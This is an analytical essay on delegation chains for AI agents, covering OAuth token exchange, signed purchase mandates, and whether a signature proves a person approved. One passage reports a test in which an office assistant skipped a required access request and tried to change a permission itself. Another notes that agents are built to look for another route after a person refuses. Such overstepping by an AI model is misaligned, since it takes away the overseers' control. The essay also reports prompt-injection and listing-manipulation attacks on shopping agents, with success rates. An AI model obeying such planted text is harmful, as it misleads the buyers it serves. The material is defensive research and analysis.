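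OAuth usually replaces the purchasing agent's statement with one from the issuer. In this case, the trading network issues a statement that the purchasing agent delegated to the ordering agent. To treat that as the purchasing agent's own statement, the arbitrator has to assume that the network has authority to make it on the purchasing agent's behalf.

### Earlier agents in an OAuth token

OAuth's standard for trading one token for another is Token Exchange, the RFC Editor's *RFC 8693*. A program that holds a token can exchange it at the authorisation server for a new one, perhaps with a narrower scope, that works at the next service. After such an exchange, the ordering agent's token might contain these fields:

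```json
{
  "iss": "trading-network",
  "sub": "account-4471",
  "aud": "chair-supplier",
  "scope": "orders.write",
  "act": {
    "sub": "ordering-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "purchasing-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The account is still Mara's. The outer "act" field identifies the agent that is acting now, and the inner one identifies the agent before it. Another exchange would add another layer. Some servers add a layer even when the same agent makes two exchanges in a row, and RFC 8693 doesn't specify whether to merge duplicates, so the number of layers is not a reliable count of agents.

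Under section 4.1 of the standard, a supplier deciding whether to accept the order may consider only the top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites this rule as a reason to create a stronger format.

The rule makes sense for access checks because the network writes the whole chain and signs it with its own key, while neither agent signs anything. But the arbitrator most needs the purchasing agent's entry, which is the link to Mara, and the standard gives that entry no weight in an access decision. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no production-ready standard traces a chain of several agents back to the person in a way that every service along the chain can verify.

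### A signed record of a delegation that never happened

In February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya reported a weakness in token exchange to the IETF's OAuth working group and called it "chain splicing". The authorisation server can receive one token for the person whose authority is in use and another for the agent that will act. It checks that each token is genuine, but RFC 8693 doesn't require it to check that they come from the same task. The server can therefore accept two valid tokens from unrelated tasks and issue a properly signed token that records a delegation nobody made.

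*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* (Chhaya, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where a cancer specialist uses an agent that writes clinical notes and a radiologist uses one that generates imaging reports. A spliced token could falsely record that the notes agent had delegated work to the report agent, which might then gain access to cancer patients' files. An auditor would see a known doctor and two registered agents, with nothing to suggest that the delegation was false.

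On the trading network, the same weakness could make Mara's purchasing agent appear to have hired an agent that only ever worked for another firm. One compromised agent in the chain is enough to cause this, even if the network is honest. An arbitrator who trusted the network's signature would then reach the wrong conclusion, even though the signature was genuine.

Chhaya infers the weakness from reading the standard, with help from AI tools, and doesn't report testing any product. He believes that no mainstream authorisation server checks whether a chain is genuine, but he hasn't surveyed them. If the second agent cooperated, the record is right about who took part but wrongly implies that someone had permitted it. The record is wrong on both points if the second agent knew nothing.

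Defenders of RFC 8693 can reply that the list of earlier actors was never meant to be relied on. Chhaya answers that once a system logs a chain, auditors will use it, and a false chain can put the blame on the wrong party. He is right about disputes like the one over the chairs, where the arbitrator would probably treat a signed list of agents as evidence whatever the standard calls it.

### The working group's replies

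Ayesha Dissanayaka, who was working on a draft about agents that act for users, agreed that the standard has a gap but objected to fixing the whole chain in advance. A purchasing agent may be unable to predict on Monday which specialist it will need on Wednesday, and a list of every agent it might use would be very long. She suggested that the agent request permission from the authorisation server each time it finds a sub-agent. The server could apply a policy or notify the user, then issue a token meant only for that sub-agent.

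Chhaya thought this would work if the server also checked that the first agent was allowed to delegate to the second. Without that check, a dishonest agent could request whatever token it needed from the server. He also warned that every delegation would need a round trip to the server, and that agents could no longer pass work to each other if the server went down.

Jeff Lombardo, an architect at Amazon Web Services, accepted that the standard's security section needs more guidance but doubted that it needs more mandatory rules. He thought each authorisation server should decide whether to allow an exchange based on the risk. He agreed that a standard format for chains of actors is needed, in a separate document. But he did not agree that every server should have to use it, because a chain that helps auditors also reveals past interactions.

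Lombardo also challenged the precedent Chhaya cited, a critical flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID login service. He traced the flaw to unsigned tokens and a missing check on which customer's system a token was for. Chhaya conceded that the connection to chain splicing "is weaker than I originally framed it", which leaves his report without a real-world case.

By then Chhaya and Lombardo were close to agreeing. Chhaya said he mainly wanted the standard to name the attacks so that developers would know to consider them. That request seems hard to refuse. Lombardo may be right that each server should judge its own risks, but developers can't judge the risk of splicing if they have never heard of it.

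### Signing each step

Four proposals would record more about each delegation, but none is a standard. Three are individual Internet-Drafts, and the fourth is a company paper whose author has also submitted its protocol as an individual Internet-Draft.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (version -00, 6 June), add a list of delegation records to the token. The record for the ordering agent might look like this, with short names in place of web addresses:

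```json
{
  "delegator_id": "purchasing-agent",
  "delegatee_id": "ordering-agent",
  "delegation_timestamp": 1788962100,
  "scope": "orders.write",
  "operation_summary": "Order 40 office chairs",
  "root_evidence_ref": "consent-monday-17",
  "delegator_signature": "signature-by-purchasing-agent",
  "as_signature": "signature-by-trading-network"
}
```

The draft requires the network to sign every record but only recommends that the delegating agent, here the purchasing agent, sign too. With its signature, the purchasing agent itself states that the ordering agent may act for it, a statement missing from ordinary OAuth. The arbitrator would then no longer have to assume that the network was acting on the purchasing agent's behalf.

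The reference to Monday's consent is optional, but without it the purchasing agent's signature does not link the record to Mara, because the signed fields do not include her account. If the agent serves 500 customers, its signature shows that it delegated to the ordering agent, but not for which customer. The arbitrator would again depend on the network to connect the record with Mara.

No record may have a broader scope than the one before it, but this doesn't guarantee that the first record matches what the user approved. In the draft's example, the screen reads "Allow shopping assistant to manage cart". The first delegation also covers inventory operations, yet every later step follows the rule because it only narrows that scope. A note in the token records that someone interpreted the user's words to include inventory operations.

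Prasad and colleagues (version -01, 15 June) offer a choice between "declared" chains, which rely on the issuer's word, and "verified" chains, in which each agent signs a proof of its own step. An agent joins the chain only when it acts towards the next service, so receiving a token is not enough. The recipient can also sign an optional acknowledgment that it accepted responsibility for the request. This acknowledgment comes closest to the two-sided delegation in the 1992 theory, and would make it harder for a chain to include an agent that knew nothing about the task.

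*OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) has token issuers, not agents, sign each delegation step. The April draft, which lapsed on 29 October, builds on a companion draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), which gives a consistent way to identify actors in tokens. Each issuer that adds an agent signs a receipt for that step and includes a hash of the previous receipt. A later issuer cannot invent an earlier issuer's receipt. But an issuer deceived by splicing during the exchange will still sign a receipt for the false step.

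Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) (Dalugoda, 2026) starts with a record of the person delegating the task, the task in plain words, and any limits on tools or on the number of agents. Each delegation adds an entry whose signature covers everything before it. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session identifier can check the whole chain without a network connection.

HDP's current version, 0.1, uses the issuer's key for all of these signatures. Separate keys for agents are planned for version 0.2. To add an entry for now, an agent must either ask the issuer to sign it or hold the issuer's key itself. If agents ask the issuer, delegation still needs a connection to the issuer, even though checking does not. If they hold the key, any of them could rewrite the chain. Until agents have their own keys, the arbitrator can't tell from HDP's signatures which agent made which statement.

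| Design | Who signs each step? | What the supplier sees | Must the issuer take part in each delegation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain token exchange | The latest issuer signs the whole token | Whichever agents the issuer lists | Yes |
| Delegation chain | The issuer, and preferably the delegating agent | Every agent, with limits if the records include them | Yes |
| Actor chain, declared | No separate signature for each step; the issuer vouches for the chain | All agents, a selection, or only the current one | Yes |
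| Actor chain, verified | The acting agent, with a commitment in the issuer's token | All agents, a selection, or only the current one | Yes |
| Actor receipts | The issuer that added the agent | The listed agents, with receipts for all or only the latest | Yes |
| HDP 0.1 | Someone using the issuer's key | The person, the task and every agent | Only if the issuer keeps its key to itself |

A verified actor chain or a delegation record with both signatures would be the best evidence in the chair dispute, because the purchasing agent's vendor could not easily deny its own agent's signature. But this requires agents to sign, and Dalugoda cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that only one of 30 deployed agent systems, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

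Even a genuine signature covers only what the agent recorded. If hostile text caused the purchasing agent to write "order 40 office chairs" in the summary but give the ordering agent different instructions, the chain would still pass verification. HDP relies on other software to check whether actions match the person's stated intent.

### What a chain reveals

A complete chain can reveal more to the supplier than Mara's firm wants it to know. It might show that the purchasing agent first consulted an agent that specialises in bankruptcy auctions, which would weaken the firm's bargaining position. Liu and colleagues warn that a complete chain exposes the relationships between agents, and that the attached consent record may contain the text Mara saw on her screen.

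The actor chains handle this best. With "actor-only" disclosure, the supplier would see the ordering agent but not the purchasing agent. A verified chain would also carry a cryptographic commitment to the earlier steps, so an auditor could later check the hidden proofs against it. But someone would have to keep those proofs. If only the purchasing agent's vendor had them, and it had reason to fear the audit, the supplier would need a court order to get them.

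HDP lets an organisation remove the person's details from a token before forwarding it, but the original signature then no longer verifies. The supplier could therefore check the signature only if it also received Mara's details.

### Organisations with no earlier link

Signed steps help only if the supplier knows whose keys signed them. The most mature work on passing authority between organisations is Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*. It is a working-group draft with IETF consensus (version -17, 19 July), and in October it was waiting for publication as a proposed standard. If the ordering agent's vendor and the supplier each ran an authorisation server, the order would go as follows:

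1. The ordering agent asks its vendor's server for a grant addressed to the supplier's server.
2. The vendor's server checks the agent's existing token and issues a signed grant.
3. The agent presents the grant to the supplier's server.
4. The supplier's server verifies the grant with a public key that it already associates with the vendor, and issues an access token of its own.
5. The agent sends the order with that token.

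The draft assumes that the two organisations have already established trust, usually by exchanging keys. If the supplier doesn't know the vendor, its server has no reason to trust the key and can refuse the request. One link between the organisations' servers can serve thousands of users and agents, which makes the requirement less restrictive, but that wouldn't help with an unfamiliar vendor on Wednesday afternoon.

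McGuinness likewise requires the supplier to decide which issuers it trusts before it fetches their keys. Otherwise, a fraudster could sign a receipt with their own key and send the supplier the address of that key to verify it. Dalugoda presents HDP as needing no outside authority, and any organisation can publish its HDP key on its website. A key published this way is reasonable evidence if the supplier already knows the firm's web address, but worthless if the address came with the order.

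Mara's original example avoided this problem because her firm and the supplier belonged to the same trading network. The problem returns when the ordering agent comes from outside that network. The practical solutions are to use agents from a network that both sides recognise, or to have an institution the supplier already trusts vouch for the outside agent's key. Neither requires the supplier to know Mara in advance, but both depend on someone having checked the agent's identity.

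Information can also change as it passes from the vendor's server to the supplier's. Mara may have a different account name on each server, and either server may remove details to protect her privacy. Schwenkschuster and colleagues allow these changes and do not define a format for the transferred details. The supplier should therefore archive the vendor's signed grant as well as the access token, which is signed only by the supplier's own server.

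The draft by Liu and colleagues is inconsistent about how earlier records are signed. In one passage, the supplier must check each record with the key of the server that issued it, but in another, the receiving server signs the earlier records again with its own key. If the supplier's server replaced the vendor's signatures in this way, the arbitrator would have only the supplier's word for everything that happened before the supplier received the order. McGuinness avoids this problem by requiring each server to pass on earlier receipts byte for byte, which makes receipts the better choice between companies.

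### When Mara cancels too late to stop a sub-agent

Suppose the ordering agent receives a 15-minute token at 13:55 on Wednesday. Mara cancels the purchase at 13:58, and the network immediately stops issuing new tokens. At 14:02 the ordering agent places the order anyway. If the supplier checks only the signature and the expiry time, it will accept the order, because the token does not expire until 14:10.

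In their draft, Liu and colleagues state that when a user withdraws the original permission, every token derived from it becomes invalid. The supplier still has to find out, either by asking the issuer about each step or by subscribing to cancellation notices, or else rely on tokens that last only 5 to 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that asking about every step may be impractical for busy services or for chains that cross organisations.

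Token lifetimes can also add up. In an example from Schwenkschuster and colleagues, the first organisation's grant and the access token that the second issues in return each last 60 seconds. An agent that uses the grant just before it expires can keep access for almost two minutes after a cancellation. HDP tokens last 24 hours by default, and HDP keeps no list of cancelled tokens. An agent issued a token at 13:55 on Wednesday could present it as valid until 13:55 on Thursday, as long as it stayed in the same session.

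Refresh tokens can make the delay much longer. Chhaya wants the server to check that the original consent is still valid before each renewal. Schwenkschuster and colleagues advise against issuing refresh tokens from the second organisation's server, because the agent could then keep its access there after the user had lost hers at her own organisation.

Cancellation limits how much any offline check can prove. The chain in the supplier's records looks the same whether Mara cancelled at 13:58 or never cancelled. For the same problem, Lampson and colleagues suggested in 1992 pairing a long-lasting certificate from an offline authority with short-lived confirmations from an online one. The supplier could similarly ask the network at 14:02 whether the permission still stood, and keep the signed answer with the order. The arbitrator could then check that answer months later without asking the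 network again.

That works well with one issuer. In a chain with three issuers, the supplier would need an answer from each, and if one server was down, it would have to either refuse what might be a valid order or accept one that Mara might have cancelled. The supplier can wait for the missing answer when the order is for chairs, but an agent booking the last seat on a flight may not be able to.

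### Two valid orders and one broken limit

The most serious gap appears when an agent delegates to two others at once. Suppose Mara meant her €6,000 to cover the chairs, delivery and assembly. The purchasing agent asks the ordering agent to buy the chairs and a freight agent to arrange the rest. It gives each a signed permission with her full €6,000 limit. The chairs cost €5,800, and delivery and assembly cost €900.

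| | Ordering agent | Freight agent | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | €6,000 | €6,000 | €6,000 |
| Spending | €5,800 | €900 | €6,700 |
| Within the limit? | Yes | Yes | No, €700 over |

Attenuation doesn't prevent this. Say Mara's limit is *B*, and the purchasing agent passes on limits of *b₁* and *b₂*. Each recipient can confirm that the limit in its own chain is no higher than Mara's (*b₁* ≤ *B* or *b₂* ≤ *B*). But Mara wanted the total spent on both orders to stay within her limit (*x₁* + *x₂* ≤ *B*, where *x₁* and *x₂* are the amounts spent). Neither the supplier nor the freight company can check the total, because each sees only its own order.

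The signed formats don't fill the gap either. Liu and colleagues cover only unbranched chains, and Prasad and colleagues don't include a method for one branch to discover another. The Agent Identity Protocol leaves actual spending to other software. Prakash treats any costs an agent adds to the record as the agent's own claims.

The arbitrator would have trouble even after seeing both orders. Whichever came second, the chairs or the freight, broke the limit, but each company had received a valid permission for up to €6,000 and had no way of knowing about the other. It would be fairer to enforce both orders and let the firm recover the extra €700 from whoever ran the purchasing agent, since that agent issued two permissions to spend the same money.

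The purchasing agent could prevent this by dividing the limit before delegating, giving the ordering agent €5,200 and the freight agent €800. The supplier and the freight company could then each check the limit that applies to them offline, and the agents' combined spending could never exceed €6,000. The drawback is that neither agent can use what the other leaves unspent. If the chairs cost €5,300 and delivery only €400, the supplier would refuse the order for the chairs even though the total was €5,700.

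Dividing the limit also depends on the purchasing agent doing it honestly. *Token Budgets* (2026) shows how a programming language can enforce honest division inside one program, for budgets that cap what agents spend on language models. If a parent agent's code sets aside one cent for a sub-task and then tries to spend it again, the code breaks Rust's ownership rules and will not compile. Even there, any code with access to the function that creates budgets can create a new one. No compiler checks a signed permission that travels between companies, so the purchasing agent can sign as many as it likes.

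The alternative is a running balance that every branch must check. *Bounded Agents* (2026) argues that OAuth delegation lacks permissions that depend on what the agent has already done. If the network kept Mara's balance, it would reserve €5,800 for the chairs, leaving €200, and then refuse the €900 freight order. The purchasing agent could then ask Mara for the missing €700. The reservation in the Authority Protocol works this way, but every order has to wait for the service that keeps the balance.

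*Bounded Agents* also applies the argument to permissions that don't involve money. An agent might be allowed to read confidential documents and to send email, but not to email those documents to an outsider. If the two permissions were split between two sub-agents, the documents could leave the firm without either sub-agent exceeding its own limits.

A running balance is harder to enforce when part of the network fails. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a design that sets aside a separate amount for each part that loses contact, and each part can spend only that amount until the connection returns. If the ordering agent's side had €5,800 and the freight agent's side had €200, the chair order could go ahead, but the €900 freight order would have to wait. The design also charges each operation at most once, so a repeated message would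 not reduce the budget twice.

The paper proves mathematically that spending stays within the original budget under stated assumptions, including that the spending goes through gateways that can observe it. If the freight agent also had the firm's card number and paid the freight company directly, the proof would hold for the spending the gateways observed, but the firm would still be €700 over Mara's limit.

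## Whether a valid signature shows that a person approved

Suppose Mara's firm has the best evidence any of these designs can produce. On Wednesday her phone displays the order for 40 chairs, she presses her thumb to the fingerprint reader, and the phone signs a mandate for that exact order. Every signature is valid. The firm still refuses to pay, and Mara tells the arbitrator that she never read the final order. The agent had asked her to approve eleven other things that day, and she wanted the request to go away.

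Nothing in the mandate contradicts her, because it contains the terms and the signature but no trace of whether she looked at them.

### Proof about a key and proof about a person

Surapani and colleagues distinguish two levels of non-repudiation. Existing technology can reliably provide key-holder non-repudiation, which proves that the holder of a private key produced a signature. Intent non-repudiation would also prove that a person understood and intended the specific effect. They call this an open problem because a language model's reasoning, which leaves no cryptographic record, comes between the task a person approves and the action that follows.

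They think more cryptography cannot show whether the person approved an action. They suggest either asking the person about each consequential action, as Mara's phone did on Wednesday, or using formal methods to prove that an action falls within the original instruction. Such a proof would need a more precise instruction than "comfortable chairs".

McCullagh and Caelli (2000) made the legal version of this objection in *Non-Repudiation in the Digital Environment*. They pointed out that the law always lets a person dispute a signature. She can say that it is a forgery, or admit that it is hers but say that someone obtained it through fraud, undue influence or unconscionable conduct. If she denies the signature, the party relying on it normally has to prove that it is genuine. Under the engineers' idea of non-repudiation, she either loses the right to dispute the signature or has to prove that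 she didn't sign, which someone with an infected computer can rarely do. McCullagh and Caelli argued that unless people sign on trustworthy computers, neither side can produce the evidence it needs.

Together these arguments make a strong case for doubting that a valid signature shows a person approved. The signature may even make an honest denial harder to believe. A valid signature can be produced without real approval in several ways, none of which requires breaking the cryptography.

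### An agent that can press "approve"

If Mara's signing key is on the laptop her agent operates, or if approval is a button in a browser the agent controls, the agent can approve its own request. It doesn't have to be malicious to do this. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes testing an office assistant that was supposed to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request and tried within seconds to change the permission itself. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a person refuses permission.

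Vuppala concludes that a record of approval means nothing if the agent can click the approval button. For risky actions, he wants a confirmation that the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check with liveness detection, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera.

Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells face checks, told a conference that with only a passkey "you have no way of knowing if it was a human that authorized it", according to Biometric Update. iProov has released open-source software called HAPS (Human Approval and Presence Specification), which is meant to supply evidence that a live person approved a specific action.

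Forrest's claim is too broad because some passkeys are easier for an agent to use than others. It is hard for an agent on a laptop to use a passkey that is stored on a separate phone and requires a fingerprint for every signature, but a passkey in a password manager on the agent's own computer may require only a click. The arbitrator should ask which device held Mara's key and what a person had to do for each signature.

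Even with a separate device, a signing key can be stolen, or a buyer can falsely claim that it was. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026) catalogues 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2, including an attacker stealing a signing key from a compromised device or guessing a weakly generated one. A protected chip makes a key very hard to copy, but malware might still make the chip sign with it. A dishonest buyer can exploit this uncertainty by claiming that their phone was hacked, which is hard to disprove.

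A face check would make that excuse much harder to believe, but it would not help assess Mara's actual statement, because she agrees that she was there.

### A screen that shows something else

A person can also press the approval button herself and sign terms she never saw. Aviv and colleagues describe two versions of this. In one, the genuine approval screen shows a summary that differs from the fields she signs, such as 40 chairs on the screen and 400 in the mandate. In the other, an attacker shows her a decoy and captures her approval for a different mandate underneath.

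This problem can also occur without AI. Blackburn and colleagues point out that two managers can approve a payment on a screen whose details don't match the file their company later sends to the bank.

The usual defence is to sign exactly what the screen displays. Aviv and colleagues want AP2's approval screen to show the exact maximum amount, indicate when a mandate doesn't restrict who gets paid, and sign only the data it displayed. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests designs that tie each approval to an action's effects and use a trusted component to display them. On 97 harmless tasks from the AgentDojo collection, every such design finished the work without wrongly blocking anything, and asked for approval an average of 0.75 times per task. This is good evidence that the method doesn't disrupt harmless work, but because the approvers were simulated, it doesn't show that a person would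 notice the wrong payee.

Even with this defence, the signature proves what the phone signed, but there is no record of what its screen displayed. The best substitute is to run the same version of the approval software on the same mandate and see what it displays. AP2's ban on language models in the approval screen makes this test more reliable, because deterministic software should display the same mandate the same way each time. However, the test can't show whether a decoy was placed in front of the real screen.

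An accurate display can also fail to tell users what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of them. A user might see a routine-looking command to run a script, but not what the script would do. Mara's order is much easier to judge, because a buyer understands a supplier's name, a quantity and a price.

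### Approval by habit

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93%. These rates don't prove that people have stopped reading the requests, because most are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too.

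Hyrax, a software blog, reports that Anthropic's human testers faced 1,053 dangerous commands and blocked 143, or 13.6%. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate stayed flat.

Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it was using the results to justify making automated review the default. The low human score is still believable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2010 and 2012 in which few people paid attention to the permissions an app requested at installation, and people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate.

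Anthropic's users do, however, reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve individual requests by reflex, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. The chair order is closer to a plan, because it is a single decision with obvious consequences. But if it was the twelfth request of Mara's day and looked like the other eleven, she may have treated it as routine.

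*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure more than trust in the agent. In 80 of the 290 file reports, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. If an approval screen for payments offered the same setting, it could sign mandates without a person deciding to approve any of them.

The obvious remedy is to ask less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask once about a whole plan and others that let the user edit a request before approving it. An edit is better evidence of approval than a tap, because someone who changes 42 chairs to 40 must have read the quantity. In the simulated sessions in *Approve What, Exactly?*, fewer requests helped only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered. The ranking of the policies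 changed with the assumptions about fatigue, so a firm can't use the simulation to determine how many requests are too many.

Firms can also measure whether people review what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long people take to approve a proposal and how often they edit or reject one. It also recommends planting proposals with serious mistakes to see whether reviewers notice, and blocking those proposals before they take effect. If Mara's approval screen had been open for one second, or if she had approved 300 requests in a row, her story would be easy to believe.

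### A mandate signed after the agent was misled

A careful reader can still approve the wrong purchase if someone has misled the agent that proposed it. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) were among the first to test this on AP2. They built a shopping agent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten ordinary trials, it ranked the products sensibly. When they hid instructions in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted what the shopper wanted. In a separate attack, a dishonest user got the agent to reveal another customer's data in two trials out of ten. The mandates remained cryptographically valid. Ten trials of one request are enough to show that the attack works, but too few to estimate how often it would succeed.

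In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran a larger test on Google's sample code for AP2 version 0.2. They assumed an honest user and a dishonest seller who controls only the text of its listings. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| What the seller's text changed | Trials | Success rate | Can a check on the transaction data stop it? |
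|---|---|---|---|
| Whose payment details the agent looked up | 50 | 90% (78.6–95.7%) | Yes, if the wallet ties each lookup to the logged-in user |
| The items, price or payee in the cart | 50 | 56% (42.3–68.8%) | Yes, by comparing the cart with the listing |
| Which of two genuine products the agent recommended | 90 | 73.3% (63.4–81.4%) | No |

The third attack is the most relevant to Mara. The seller's text makes a false claim about stock or product lines but gives the agent no instructions. Suppose the supplier also sold a suitable chair for €120, but its page falsely said that chair was discontinued. The agent would propose the €145 chair, and every field in the mandate would be accurate. Mara could read the whole mandate and still approve it, because the €120 chair would not appear on her screen.

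These rates are for a persistent attacker. Louck and colleagues refined the wording over three rounds, and the first attack's success rate rose from 32% to 90%. They also tested the third attack on a newer model than the first two, and it succeeded only 23.3% of the time on the older model. No people took part, so the study doesn't show how many shoppers would have noticed an altered cart.

The third attack's success rate depended heavily on the model. It worked on all 17 Google models tested, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%, but succeeded only 1.2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which tended to check the claim with the seller or suggest another product. An arbitrator can't tell from a mandate how carefully the agent checked what it read.

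AP2's developers expect attacks like these and rely on signed limits to contain the damage. The sample agent in the main test had no limits in its mandates. Louck and colleagues applied the limits from AP2's other sample agent to a further set of manipulated purchases. A list of allowed payees stopped all 634 redirected payments, and a ceiling at the requested price stopped all 534 inflated ones. The ceiling let through all 597 unrequested extras because they hadn't changed the total. Signed limits are worth having, but they can't show that the agent chose well.

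Louck and colleagues' defence compares the cart with a record of what the seller displayed. It blocked the first two attacks without stopping legitimate purchases, but accepted all 68 carts produced by the third. For those, they propose asking the user whenever the agent picks the more expensive of two matching products. This rule flagged all 68 carts. It also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases of the more expensive product, all by shoppers who hadn't stated a budget. As they describe it, the user isn't asked when there is a budget, so Mara, who set a €6,000 limit, probably wouldn't be warned about the €120 chair. They acknowledge that the rule depends on the user reading the question.

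Aviv and colleagues show how a seller can get an agent to widen a mandate's limits. On a test system, a user asks for one camera for at most $50, and the seller claims in its terms that the payment may need up to $80 of headroom. The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on who gets paid. The approval screen displays both facts along with the seller's explanation, the user approves, and the seller charges $80. The researchers propose that the screen reject any maximum above the user's own limit. That limit would have to come directly from the user, because a misled agent might pass on the wrong figure.

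### One mandate, used twice

A genuine approval can also be used for an order it was not meant for. If Mara's agent resends the mandate after a network fault, or someone copies it from a log and submits it again, the supplier could deliver 80 chairs on the basis of one thumbprint.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, propose two checks at the moment of payment. The researchers work at eBay. Their first check ties the mandate to its context with a hash:

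*H* = SHA256(task ∥ agent ∥ merchant ∥ scope)

The symbol ∥ means the items are joined together. The verifier computes *H* from the incoming request and compares it with the value signed in the mandate, so a mandate for one merchant fails at another. For the second check, each mandate contains a unique number, which the verifier records on first use and refuses after that. It looks the number up and records it in a single step, so two copies that arrive together can't both succeed.

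Lan and colleagues ran simulated attacks with each check switched on and off:

| Checks beyond signature and expiry | Same order sent twice | Mandate redirected to another task or merchant |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accepted | Accepted |
| Single use | Stopped | Accepted |
| Context | Accepted | Stopped |
| Both | Stopped | Stopped |

With both checks, the verifier stopped every attack and took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second. The perfect score is unsurprising, because finding reuse requires checking for it, and a verifier that records every number is very unlikely to miss it. The useful findings are that both checks are necessary and fast.

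The plain verifier's failure is also weak evidence about AP2 today. Lan and colleagues published in February, and Aviv and colleagues report that AP2 version 0.2, released in April, added defences against replay. Aviv and colleagues still list replay as a medium-severity threat, and score it slightly higher where several agents could use the same mandate at once.

Single use is harder to enforce for Monday's limits than for Wednesday's order. Lan and colleagues' verifier stores a mandate's number for only 60 seconds and rejects any mandate older than that. This works if the agent presents a mandate as soon as Mara has signed it. An approval that runs from Monday to Friday needs a verifier that stores its number until Friday.

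Refusing every repeat also causes problems for honest agents. If the supplier saved the order but its reply got lost, the agent can't tell whether the chairs are coming. Vuppala's design handles this better because an identical retry returns the original tracking number without creating a second request.

Replay is the easiest of these failures for the arbitrator to resolve. If the supplier presents two orders under the same single-purchase mandate, Mara approved at most one of them. Neither check helps if someone misled the agent before the mandate's first use, a problem that Lan and colleagues leave open.

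### The privacy cost of lasting signatures

Evidence that can convince any outsider can also convince people Mara never wanted to inform. If a log of her purchases leaked, she could deny it, because a log is only an assertion. Leaked mandates would be harder to deny because they come with proof.

People have already had this argument about email signatures. Under a standard called DKIM, mail providers sign outgoing messages so that the receiving server can detect forged senders. The server needs the signature only during delivery, but the signature can remain verifiable for years. In 2016, WikiLeaks published emails stolen from John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, and readers could use DKIM to confirm that many were genuine.

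In 2020 the cryptographer Matthew Green asked Google to replace its DKIM keys regularly and publish the old private ones. Anyone could then forge old signatures, so they would no longer prove anything, but spam filters would work as before. The objection was that journalists and the public benefit when they can authenticate leaked messages from powerful people. Green replied that email users had never asked for a permanent guarantee of authenticity, and that such a guarantee also helps thieves and blackmailers.

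Green's remedy doesn't work well for mandates, because people keep them for disputes that may arise months later. If Mara's old private key were public, the firm could say the supplier had used it to forge the order. Publishing the key might be acceptable after the deadline for bringing a claim, although anyone who had got an independent time-stamp on the mandate before then could still prove it was genuine.

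The more practical protections limit who sees the evidence and for how long. AP2 can hide individual fields, but Aviv and colleagues warn that if the random values protecting those fields are weak, outsiders may be able to link a person's transactions. They also note that deleting personal data to meet legal duties can destroy evidence needed in a dispute. Surapani and colleagues find the same conflict between privacy and evidence in detailed logs, which may contain the full task, personal data and the model's intermediate reasoning, making them attractive to thieves. They suggest encrypting sensitive fields, restricting access to stated purposes and managing how long records are kept.

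A signed mandate to buy office chairs poses little privacy risk. But someone who buys a pregnancy test or donates to a banned political group may be safer with an ordinary transaction record, which she can deny, than with a signature that anyone can verify. This is a good reason not to require a signed mandate for every purchase.

### What the firm can still dispute

Defenders of signatures can accept all of these failures and still have a good reply. People sign leases and insurance forms without reading them, and courts usually hold them to the terms unless there was fraud or something similar. A handwritten signature doesn't prove understanding either, but it is useful because it makes the agreement harder for the signer to deny.

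The mandate likewise reduces the firm's general denials to a few specific claims, most of which the arbitrator can investigate:

| What the firm might claim | What the mandate contributes | What else would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changed the price | It disproves the claim, because a different price would not match the signature | Nothing |
| Someone else used Mara's key | It identifies the key | Where the key was, and what the phone required before signing |
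| The screen showed different terms | It contains the terms that the phone signed | The same version of the approval software, run on the same mandate |
| The supplier's page misled the agent | It fixes which chair the agent chose, and at what price | A copy of Wednesday's listing and the agent's own records |
| The supplier used one approval for two orders | It shows that she approved one | The supplier's list of orders |
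| Mara didn't read the order | Nothing | How long the screen was open, and how many requests came before it |

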